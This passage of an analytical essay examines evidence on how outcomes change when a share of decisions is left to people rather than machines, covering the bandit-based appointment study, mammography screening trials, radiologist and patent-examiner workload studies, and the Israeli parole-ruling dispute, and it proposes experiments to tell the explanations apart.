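The published curve's 95% confidence bands come from repeating the bandit search 100 times on the same human answers, so they show how much the search varies, not how much the results would vary with another 800 people. More repeats would narrow the bands without adding any information about people. If the search spread its rounds evenly, the 100 repeats would draw about 12,500 answers for each b from only 400 real ones, using each about 31 times, and the bands would be five to six times too narrow.

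As a rough estimate, if totals at the same b had a standard deviation of one patient, the average of 400 tasks would have a standard error of .05. The averages for two values of b done by separate groups would have to differ by about .14 of a patient before chance became an unlikely explanation. The true uncertainty may be larger, because the 6,400 tasks used only 40 distinct samples, so many participants worked on the same patients.

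Neighboring values of b are also harder to compare because different people did the even and odd values. If the people with even values were slightly better at the task, every even value would look too good. Comparing 18 with 20 avoids this problem because the same 400 people did both.

UCB1 can also distort the averages. It tries a value of b less often after poor early results, so the low average remains, but it tries the value again after good early results, which brings the average back down. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, prove that the average for any given option therefore tends to be too low after a fixed number of rounds. Picking the option with the highest average biases the result upward, since an option with lucky results is more likely to rank first. Repeating the search doesn't remove either bias.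 We can't tell from this how large the biases were in CoMatch, but a plain average of the 400 stored results at each b would avoid the downward bias.

The skill groups have a more serious problem, because the researchers formed them from the same results they then plotted. Suppose all 800 participants were equally skilled and differed only in luck. Luck would matter most on the large tasks, where a person determines nearly the whole total. The top group would contain many people who had been lucky at large b, so its curve would rise toward 20, while the bottom group's curve would fall there because many of its members had been unlucky. The study shows roughly this pattern.

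Participants surely differed in skill, but the peaks at 20, 15 and 18 can't show how much the best share depends on skill. The groups are also small. If even and odd values were equally common in each group, the middle group's peak at 15 is based on about 80 tasks for each value of b.

### What the published data could still show

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues have released their data and code, so other researchers could check much of this without recruiting anyone. The most useful first step would be to calculate the difference between b = 18 and b = 20 for each of the 400 people who did both. Resampling the participants and patient groups, rather than repeating the bandit search, would give a realistic range for the average difference. If that range included zero, there would be little point in explaining the fall.

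If the fall held up, the next step would be to calculate O(b), J(b) and L(b). The true attendance chances are known for every patient and slot, so a solver can find the best arrangement for each task and the best way to complete each unfinished one. A steady loss per finished booking would suggest constant error, while one that grew with b would suggest harder judgement. If most of the fall were in L(b), the time limit would be the main cause.

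Researchers could also have the algorithm place the unfinished patients. This would recover less than in the radar task, because the person may already have filled the places that the algorithm would have used. With two patients left, the algorithm has two possible arrangements if the open places are in different slots, and only one if they are in the same slot. The result would show how much of the peak at 18 depends on random bookings, but the algorithm might not do much better than chance with the last few patients.

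A fairer test of skill would group participants by their results on some tasks and plot their results on the others. For example, researchers could rank people by their results on tasks with 5 to 12 patients and see where the curve peaks among the larger tasks. Luck on the larger tasks would then not affect who was in which group.

### Better ways to search

When the answers are already on file, nobody loses an appointment while the search tries a bad value of b, so the aim is to name the best value at the end. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) measures success by *simple regret*, the gap between the best option and the one recommended. According to *On Sequential Elimination Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2016), methods that keep losses low during the search can do poorly by this measure, because they spend few rounds on options that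 seem inferior. In an exercise in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, readers prove that trying all the options in turn makes the expected simple regret shrink almost exponentially once there are enough rounds.

UCB1 also estimates the value of each b separately, so it doesn't use results at 17 and 19 to estimate the value at 18. *Unimodal Bandits* (Combes and Proutiere, 2014) shows that if the curve has a single peak, the search can concentrate on the b that currently looks best and its immediate neighbors. In the long run, regret then grows at a rate that doesn't depend on how many other values of b there are. But this requires knowing in advance that the curve has only one peak, and a matching task can have a dip in the middle, as the example with Mira and Tom shows.

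*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with CoMatch, uses a weaker assumption, that small changes in the setting cause small changes in the result. Its method divides the range of settings in half and tries the middle of each half. It then drops any part that does much worse than the best, divides the rest again and repeats, with more trials at each step. On data from the paper's experiment, the method found a good setting with fewer trials than an even search over 100 settings.

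In that experiment, 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game about containing a forest fire on a ten-by-ten grid. On each turn, the player chose one burning tile to put out. An AI agent scored the burning tiles, and the player could choose only among those with scores close to the highest. A setting from 0 to 1 determined how close the scores had to be. Near 0, the player could usually pick only the highest-scoring tile, and at 1 they could pick any burning tile.

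Players did best when their choice was limited but not removed, at settings of about .08 to .12. They lost about 30% less forest than players with a free choice and 2.3% less than the agent alone. The 2.3% gain was statistically significant (p = .01), but Straitouri and colleagues appear to have tested it on the same games they used to find the best setting, which tends to exaggerate the advantage.

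Players made one decision on every turn at every setting, so the peak in this game can't come from giving them too many decisions. Limiting their choice helped because it ruled out many bad moves but still let them overrule the agent when the leading options were close.

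## Evidence from clinics and patent offices

Breast cancer screening provides the best evidence of how real outcomes change when people do less of the work. In most European programs, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), although very few of the women have cancer. Hospitals therefore have a strong reason to have a machine do some of the reading, and several have measured the results.

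### One reader instead of two

MASAI, a randomized trial in southwest Sweden, screened about 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total.

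The program decided only how many radiologists would read each mammogram. At least one read every mammogram, and only radiologists could recall a woman for more tests. Humans therefore reviewed 100% of cases in both groups, but the program reduced the average number of human opinions per case.

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
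| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last row comes from the trial's final results, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's target of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but it doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers.

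Gommers and colleagues also report that screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Each extra cancer found at screening raises this percentage, whether or not finding it helped the woman. The interval rates imply that about 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group appeared in the two years after screening, so the totals, including those found at screening, were about 420 and 355. Two random groups of this size should have had similar totals. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Chance may explain part of the gap. The rest would be cancers that would have appeared later, or never. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade early growths, which suggests that many were worth finding.

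The radiologists also saw what the program had found, so fewer readings alone did not cause the increase in detection. They could see the risk score from the start, and at the end of each reading they turned on marks that highlighted suspicious areas. They had instructions to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, though they recalled only 38.9% of these women. Hernström and colleagues intended the scores to make radiologists more alert where cancer was common and less inclined to raise false alarms where it was rare. A third group, with two readers who both saw the program's output, would have shown how much the second reader still added.

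The trial also provides little evidence about the effects of workload. The same 16 radiologists read mammograms for both groups, and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's to read. If the lighter workload left them fresher, the control group benefited too.

The radiologists' skill with the program may have changed during the trial. AI-supported reading found 20% more cancers than standard reading among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got used to the program and came to trust it more.

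### Leaving scans unread

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 screening sites. The AI program tagged 56.7% of mammograms as normal, marked 1.5% as highly suspicious, and left the rest unlabelled. If a radiologist judged a highly suspicious mammogram to be clear, the program displayed a warning to look again. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, so the program made no decisions alone.

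Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same number of women either way. But the study wasn't randomized. Radiologists chose whether to use the program for each mammogram, and some used it to get quickly through those tagged normal before switching to their usual software for the others. This badly biased the raw comparison. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for the bias by giving most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to be read with or without the program. Several checks supported the correction, but it depends on having identified everything that influenced the radiologists' choices.

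They also calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged normal, the human share would have fallen from 100% to about 43%. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group (instead of 17.6%), and recalls would have been 15% lower. In the AI group, radiologists found only 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms tagged normal. At the average of 39 seconds per reading, two readers would together spend about 170 hours on such mammograms for each cancer found.

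This calculation may understate what people can add. Among mammograms that the program tagged as normal, radiologists who used it found 1.3 cancers per 10,000. In the control group, where neither reader used the program, radiologists found 2.3 per 10,000 (25 among 107,164). At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 such cancers instead of 20. The tag may have made them look less closely, in which case the 20 cancers reflect what people add when they already expect to find nothing. But the numbers are small, and chance or the choice of software could also explain the difference.

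A Spanish trial has since tested leaving low-risk mammograms to AI alone. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast* (2026) compared two strategies on the same 31,301 women. In the first, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the second, an AI program classified low-risk scans as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The second strategy needed 63.6% fewer readings and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under the first. It also recalled 14.8% more women, so it failed the trial's test for keeping recalls under control.

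ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a page from the program's maker, gives recall rates of 4.8% without the strategy and 5.5% with it. For every 10,000 women, the strategy therefore found about ten more cancers and recalled about 60 more women who had none. The company notes that the program's current US clearance and European certification do not cover leaving scans unread by a person.

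Leaving scans unread can't find cancers, so the extra detections must have come from how radiologists read the remaining scans, with the program's help and possibly with more attention to each one. The trial compares a human share of 100% without AI with one of about 36% with AI, so it can't show how much of the result came from the smaller share.

The result for digital breast tomosynthesis, which produces a layered image, is closer to what a planner needs. Among the roughly 14,000 women who had this type of scan, detection and recall stayed about the same while readings fell by 65.5%. Similar outcomes at such different shares of human decisions could mean that the curve relating outcomes to that share is flat between the two points, or that it rises to a peak between them.

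### Accuracy at many thresholds

Two earlier studies used old mammograms for which the radiologists' original decisions were on record. They replaced some of those decisions with a machine's and calculated the results for many different shares of decisions left to the radiologists.

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) describes *decision referral*, in which a machine labels a scan normal if its score is below a lower threshold, labels it suspicious if the score is above an upper threshold, and refers the rest to a radiologist. The table shows results from two German sites whose scans were not used to train the machine. The middle four rows use the same upper threshold. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, assuming 60 cancers per 10,000 women.

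| Scans the machine clears | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared | Missed cancers per 10,000 women | False alarms per 10,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (radiologist alone) | 87.2% | 93.4% | 7.7 | 656 |
| 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 5.4 | 666 |
| 53.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 5.6 | 626 |
| 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 6.1 | 567 |
| 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% | 7.0 | 477 |
| 91.3% (machine alone) | 84.6% | 91.3% | 9.2 | 865 |

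The machine alone was worse than a radiologist on both measures, but dividing the scans between them worked better than using either alone. The best arrangement in the table has the machine clear 73.8% of scans if a missed cancer does as much harm as 50 false alarms, but only 44.5% if it does as much harm as 500. A false alarm here means only that one reader flagged the scan, since a panel of radiologists would review it before recalling the woman.

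The radiologists had made their decisions years earlier, so the human reading of each scan is the same in every row. The peak therefore comes only from how the scans were ordered. The table would not show whether people who read half as many scans became more careful or lost skill. The data also include only cancers that at least one of the two original readers caught, so they leave out any that the machine might have found but both readers missed.

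Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every confident decision the machine made. PRAIM later tested a version of the same approach, from the same company, with radiologists who could reject the machine's decisions. They saw 2,233 warnings about scans they had judged clear and changed their minds after 1,077 (48%), which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected warnings were correct.

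The second study, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), introduced CoDoC, a system that learns when to defer to clinicians. A journal version followed in 2023. CoDoC uses records of past cases to estimate how often the machine and the clinicians are right at each confidence score, and it defers at the scores where the clinicians do better. It smooths the estimates so that a few unusual cases don't determine the thresholds.

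In a test on 25,856 British women, the usual two readers, with a third opinion when needed, had found 67.6% of cancers and cleared 96.1% of healthy women. CoDoC raised these figures to 68.3% and 96.9%, and reduced human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7.

CoDoC also gives an example of a curve with its peak at zero. Dvijotham and colleagues applied it to five commercial programs that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, using records from Dhaka. Deferring some X-rays to radiologists helped three of the programs but not the two most accurate ones. To test whether a better rule would help those two, the researchers allowed up to ten separate ranges of scores to be deferred and gave the system the unfair advantage of training on the test cases, but deferral still gained almost nothing. Radiologists may have been right on some X-rays that these two programs got wrong, but the confidence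 score could not be used to identify those X-rays.

These results also rely on old human decisions. A British study of 50,000 women, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, partly avoided this. It replaced the second reader with AI and had 22 readers make new decisions on the 8,732 cases that needed a further opinion. The readers corrected many of the program's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women who were later found to have cancer. A simulation with fixed human decisions would not have shown either effect.

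Plotting all these studies on one graph, with the human share along the bottom, would be misleading, as the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* shows. It combined three prospective studies and found a detection rate 13% higher with AI, but it advises against using the figure because the studies addressed different questions. In one study, a single reader used AI, while in another, AI replaced one of two readers.

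Comparing several arrangements in one setting is more informative. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple* modeled two arrangements in which AI served as the second reader for some scans. One saved 44% of the reading work and missed one cancer that routine screening had found. The other saved 37% and missed none. These are two points on the same curve relating work saved to cancers missed, but the study did not observe radiologists working at either workload.

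### Errors in long shifts

Other research measures how the quality of human work changes with load when no machine shares the cases. *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (Hanna et al., 2018) examined a year of work at a company whose radiologists read scans for distant hospitals. Later reviews found 4,294 major errors in 2.9 million examinations, or about 0.15%. Shifts with an error tended to be longer and to include more examinations than shifts without one. Errors came about nine hours into a shift on average and were most common between the tenth and twelfth hours.

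The difference in volume is weaker evidence than it appears, because a radiologist who reads more scans has more chances to make an error even if she is equally accurate on each one. Suppose half of all shifts have 50 scans and half have 150, and the error rate is always 0.15% per scan. Shifts with at least one error would then average about 124 scans, and shifts without one about 96. To show that volume lowers accuracy, we need the error rate per scan at each volume.

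The timing of the errors is more suggestive of fatigue. Errors spread evenly over a 12-hour shift would come six hours in on average. But a late peak could have other causes. Radiologists may read more scans in those hours, or harder ones, and the end of a shift may fall in the middle of the night. The true error rate was probably well above 0.15%, since reviewers can count only the errors they notice.

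None of this shows how many scans a radiologist should read, since that also depends on how well a machine would do on the same scans.

### Patent examiners with less time

A rule at the US patent office allows a better comparison, because it changes how much time the same person has. Examiners decide whether an invention is new enough to deserve a patent, and spend about 19 hours on the average application. The office expects them to work faster as they rise through the pay grades. If a mid-grade examiner gets 20 hours for an application, a junior one (GS-7) gets about 29 and a senior one (GS-14) about 15.

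Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used this rule in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* They followed individual examiners through their promotions, using records of more than a million applications. Comparing each examiner with herself removes lasting differences in strictness between examiners. They also controlled for years of experience to separate the effect of a promotion from that of gradual learning.

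After promotions that gave them less time per application, patent examiners searched less for earlier inventions, rejected fewer applications because of them and granted more patents. From the junior to the senior grades, the time per application roughly halved and the grant rate rose by well over ten percentage points. This makes sense because examiners have to find and explain a reason to reject an application, but can simply grant it if they run out of time.

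Junior examiners may reject too many applications, so a higher grant rate is not necessarily worse. Frakes and Wasserman therefore checked how the same inventions fared at the European and Japanese patent offices, which spend more on each application. The additional US patents were less likely than others to be granted there. This supports the view that many of them were mistakes, although the foreign offices apply somewhat different laws.

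Promotion to senior examiner also brings the authority to sign one's own decisions, so some of the increase could come from losing a supervisor's check. This can't easily explain increases at earlier promotions, which shorten the time without giving that authority. Managers may also promote examiners who have already begun to work quickly, and granting is often quicker than rejecting. A change that began before the promotion would support this explanation, while a sudden change afterward would suggest that the new time limit was the cause.

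The study gives good evidence, from many years of real work, that people make worse decisions when they have less time for each case. But people decided every application, so the study did not vary the share of decisions left to people or compare them with a machine.

The screening studies have the opposite gap, since they compare different amounts of human reading but don't measure how a radiologist's accuracy changes with workload. The patent results can't fill this gap because the work is different. An examiner who loses a few hours can skip part of a search, while the radiologists in PRAIM typically spent 16 seconds on a mammogram tagged normal and 30 seconds on one with no tag. Studies in clinics would have to measure how much a lighter workload would help radiologists.

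## Telling the explanations apart

In the ten-case example, the number of correct decisions peaked at almost the same value for two different reasons. When the person's accuracy stayed steady, the total peaked at 9.05 with four or five cases deferred to her, because she had no advantage on the rest. When her accuracy fell with each extra case, the total peaked at 9.06 with three deferred, because a fourth would have lowered her accuracy on the others too much.

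A manager who saw only the totals near the peak would need several hundred batches to tell which curve they followed. The difference matters because a second person would raise the peak if load is the problem but wouldn't help if ordering is.

### What each explanation predicts

We can separate the explanations by changing one condition at a time. The table shows what should follow from three such changes. In hurried judgement, people finish every case but less carefully. The table lists this separately from unfinished cases because returning leftover cases to the machine helps only when people leave cases unfinished.

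| Explanation | Deferring cases at random instead of by rank | More time or staff for the same cases | The same test case at different loads and positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The peak disappears and the curve becomes a straight line | No change | Equal accuracy everywhere |
| Unfinished cases | The peak remains | The fall shrinks or disappears | Equal accuracy if finished, but more left unfinished at high load |
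| Hurried judgement | The peak remains | The fall shrinks or disappears | Lower accuracy at high load, even early in the batch |
| Fatigue | The peak usually remains | More time changes little, but more staff helps | Lower accuracy late in a session, with recovery after rest |
| Delay | The peak remains | Waits shorten and the peak moves to a larger share | Equal accuracy, but later decisions when the queue is long |
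| Changed effort in response to the mix of cases | The mix is the same at every share, so the peak disappears | Little change | Accuracy depends on the surrounding cases |
| Statistical error | The peak moves or disappears, as it would in any repeat | The same | No consistent pattern |

The fatigue row includes the word "usually" because the curve for random deferral will flatten but never fall if even a tired person does better than the machine on an average case.

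### Running the tests

To test random deferral, a program picks b cases at random from each batch for the person to decide, and the experimenter counts the correct decisions in the whole batch. It is enough to test b at none, half and all of the batch. If people decide equally well at every load, the total at half is the average of the totals at none and all. In the ten-case example, steady accuracy gives totals of 8.25, 8.375 and 8.50, which lie on a line. Falling accuracy gives 8.25, 8.28 and 7.30, so the middle total is about half a correct decision above the average of the other two. A bend in this direction shows that people get worse as they receive more cases, but not why. A bend in the other direction would suggest that practice improves them. The test assumes that cases are independent, so it wouldn't work for booking appointments, where one patient's place affects another's.

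The next test varies the time limit while keeping the share of deferred cases fixed. People get two, three or four minutes for a set of cases. Ordering can't explain any difference between the groups, because the deferred cases are the same. If extra time only increases the number of finished cases, people had been running out of time. If it also raises accuracy on the finished cases, they had been hurrying. The combined error rates that Kaza and colleagues report for the radar task can't separate these two effects. People should also work through the cases in random order. If they start with the easy ones, a longer limit lets them reach harder cases, and their accuracy on finished cases could fall even if their judgement improved.

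Planted test cases with known answers measure judgement more directly. One person might get a case third in a batch of six, and another might get the same case eleventh in a batch of twelve. If the experimenter assigns loads and positions at random, and nobody sees the same case twice, any consistent difference in accuracy must come from the load or the position. The experimenter needs about 600 test decisions at each load to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 87% to 81%. Positives should be as rare among the test cases as among the real ones, because people detect a larger share of positives when they are common.

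If the reviewers in the code reviews that Yu and colleagues studied approve more because the agents' code has improved, they should catch planted faults as often as before, but if they have become habituated, they should miss more.

If hard cases tend to arrive late, accuracy will fall during a session even for someone who never tires. Shuffling the cases removes this problem, but only if the experimenter also decides in advance where the session ends, because a person who can stop at any time may stop just before a long case.

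Experimenters need no new participants to test the effect of returning unfinished cases to the machine. They can score the same answers twice, once with the original random or missing decisions and once with the machine's decisions in their place. If the fall disappears in the second scoring, unfinished cases caused it. If some of it remains, people may have judged worse under load or spent their time on the wrong cases.

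In an "at most b" test, the planner defers a case only if she expects the person to do better than the machine, based on the person's accuracy when deciding one case at a time. If that accuracy holds steady as the person takes on more cases, the total levels off instead of falling. If accuracy falls with load, the person is still right 91% of the time on a single case, so the planner will defer up to six cases. The total then reaches 9.06 at a ceiling of three, falls to 8.76 at six and stays there. If the total falls as the ceiling rises, the planner has therefore misjudged either the machine or the person's accuracy under load.

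### One experiment that combines the main tests

Three of these changes fit into a single experiment with eight kinds of round. Each round has ten cases. The person decides four or eight of them, the system chooses which ones by rank or at random, and the time limit is either the same for every round or proportional to the number they decide. Each participant does one round of each kind, in random order, with rests in between. Every round also includes one test case at a random position, which doesn't count toward the total.

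The next table uses the earlier versions of the ten-case example to show how the total would change if the person's cases increased from four to eight. In the unfinished-cases row, the person has time for only four cases under the fixed limit, and a coin flip decides the rest. In the hurried-judgement row, accuracy falls with load only under the fixed limit.

| Cause | By rank, fixed limit | At random, fixed limit | By rank, time in proportion | At random, time in proportion |
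|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering alone | −0.27 | +0.10 | −0.27 | +0.10 |
| Ordering and unfinished cases | −1.67 | −1.30 | −0.27 | +0.10 |
| Ordering and hurried judgement | −0.91 | −0.54 | −0.27 | +0.10 |
| Ordering and fatigue | −0.47 | −0.10 | −0.47 | −0.10 |

If ordering is the only cause, the total rises instead of falling once the system picks at random which cases to leave to people. If the time limit also matters, the total rises only if people also get time in proportion to the number of cases they receive. If people tire, the total still falls after both changes. To tell whether people under the fixed limit ran out of time or hurried, one can check how many cases they finished and how accurate they were on test cases.

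The test cases can also show whether people's effort changes. With the same load and time limit, people should do equally well on a given test case whether the other cases were chosen by rank or at random. If they do worse when the other cases are easy, the mix is affecting their attention.

The difference between −0.10 and +0.10 in the last column is the hardest result to establish and would take roughly 500 participants. That many participants would also provide about 1,000 test decisions for each combination of load and time limit, enough to detect a six-point fall in accuracy.

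Testing delay requires a separate trial, because all cases in a round are available from the start. Cases would have to arrive over a working day, and only the number of staff could differ between days. If delay were the cause, extra staff would shorten waits and raise the total value without changing accuracy.

### Three statistical errors

A noisy flat curve nearly always appears to have a peak. If an experiment tests 16 values of b, each with a true average of 12.00 correct decisions and a standard error of 0.05, the highest measured average is expected to be about 12.09, and seven times out of eight it will fall between the two ends. A researcher who reports the highest point will therefore find an advantage for sharing the work where none exists. The remedy is to choose the best b using half of the data and measure its advantage on the other half.

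A search that adapts to its own results can also distort the averages. In a simple search, a program tries one value of b, which succeeds half the time. The program drops that value after a failure and tries it once more after a success.

| Results | Probability | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 1/2 | 0 |
| Success, then failure | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| Success, then success | 1/4 | 1 |

The expected average is 0.375, although the true success rate is 0.5. This bias can make a curve look too steep on both sides of its peak, because the search soon stops trying values that do badly at first. Repeating the search many times and taking the mean of the averages would still give 0.375. Dividing the total successes by the total trials across all the searches would give 0.5, and so would trying every value equally often.

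A pooled curve can also peak at a share that is best for nobody, for example when half of the people work fast and half work slowly.

| Human share b | Fast workers | Slow workers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| 15 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 12.1 |
| 20 | 13.0 | 10.0 | 11.5 |

The average is highest at 15 cases, but fast workers do best with 20 and slow workers with 10. Giving each group its best number would raise the average from 12.1 to 12.4. Something similar may have happened in the appointment experiment by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, where the pooled curve peaked at 18 and the top group's at 20. However, the researchers formed those groups from the same results.

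### The parole decisions

Different sessions can also contribute to different points on a pooled curve, one of the problems in a long dispute about Israeli judges. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 parole board rulings made by eight judges over 50 days. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges approved about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none at the end. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions had tired the judges, who then chose the easier option of leaving things as they were.

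In a statistical model that included both the number of decisions and the time spent, only the number of decisions predicted the rulings. But the two were closely correlated (0.72), so this is weak evidence that deciding cases, rather than the passing of time, caused the decline.

The fall to almost zero depends on the last few positions in each session, where few cases were heard. Approval fell by about 65 percentage points in the published curve, which covers the first 95% of cases, but by only about 45 points in the first 80%. Also, 48.4% of the refusals were postponements to a later hearing, so a judge who put off a case before lunch was counted as having refused it.

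Nobody had randomized the order of the cases. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and learned that boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break. Prisoners without lawyers usually came last. They made up about a third of cases and succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. This could explain only part of the decline, because approval would fall by 20 percentage points even if every early prisoner had a lawyer and every late one had none. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for lawyers, but didn't report whether it was still as large.

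Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed how planning the day could produce a similar pattern. Favorable rulings took 7.37 minutes on average and unfavorable ones 5.21. Glöckner simulated a judge who never tires and rules favorably on 36% of cases, whatever their position. She works for up to an hour at a time and leaves any case that would run over to start the next session. With five minutes left, only 12% of the favorable cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of the unfavorable ones, so about 13% of the cases that fit are favorable, instead of 36%. In the simulation, the approval rate started at about 45% and fell to nearly zero.

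This judge needs a rough idea of how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say that judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. Glöckner therefore also simulated a judge who stops only after a case has passed the limit. The decline disappeared at first, but it returned, at about 15 points, when he left out the last 5% of each session and made neighboring rulings slightly alike, as they were in the real data. He concluded that time planning could account for a drop of between 15 and 45 points. It could not easily explain why approval was as high as 65% at the start of the day.

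Newer data from the same boards show a smaller decline. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), who include two of the original researchers, analyzed 804 rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008. Approval fell from about 60% to 30%. After adjusting for differences between cases, the decline was 1.38 percentage points for each later position. Meier and colleagues suggest that the original decline was steeper because that study left out the last 5% of cases. Their own exclusion of postponements may also have contributed to the difference.

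The decline appeared among prisoners with and without lawyers, which makes it unlikely that lawyers explain all of it. The evidence against time planning is more mixed. If judges saved long cases for after the break, cases should get shorter during a session, and Meier and colleagues found no clear change. But their estimate is so imprecise that cases could have become almost three minutes shorter over ten positions, which is more than the average difference in length between favorable and unfavorable rulings. A better check left out the last five minutes of every session, where time planning should matter most, and the decline stayed about the same size.

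The two studies also disagree about how the order of cases was set. Danziger and colleagues write that it depended almost entirely on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. Meier and colleagues report that, according to officials, the prison service set it at random. In the newer data, 11 of the 12 characteristics they checked had no clear link with position, but prisoners heard later were less likely to have a lawyer, which a purely random order would not normally produce.

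Even a real decline in approval would not show that late decisions were worse, because the refusals could have been correct. Meier and colleagues provide some evidence on this: prisoners whose cases were heard later were more likely to return to prison. If the order of cases affected this only through the parole decision, parole lowered a prisoner's chance of returning by about 64 percentage points, so the late refusals did harm. That is a very large effect when only 42% of all the prisoners returned, and the plausible range runs from 13 points to more than 100. Alternatively, higher-risk prisoners may have tended to come later for reasons that the case files don't show, in which case judges had good reason to refuse more of them.

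The size and cause of the decline therefore remain in dispute. Access to both sets of records is restricted, but Meier and colleagues report that Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2017) reproduced the main patterns in the original data. A parole board could settle much of this dispute by drawing the order of cases by lot and deciding in advance which cases each session will cover. Researchers would record every case under its assigned position, even if the judge postponed it. If approval still fell, neither lawyers nor time planning could be the cause. Some breaks without food would then help separate the effect of hunger from that of needing rest.
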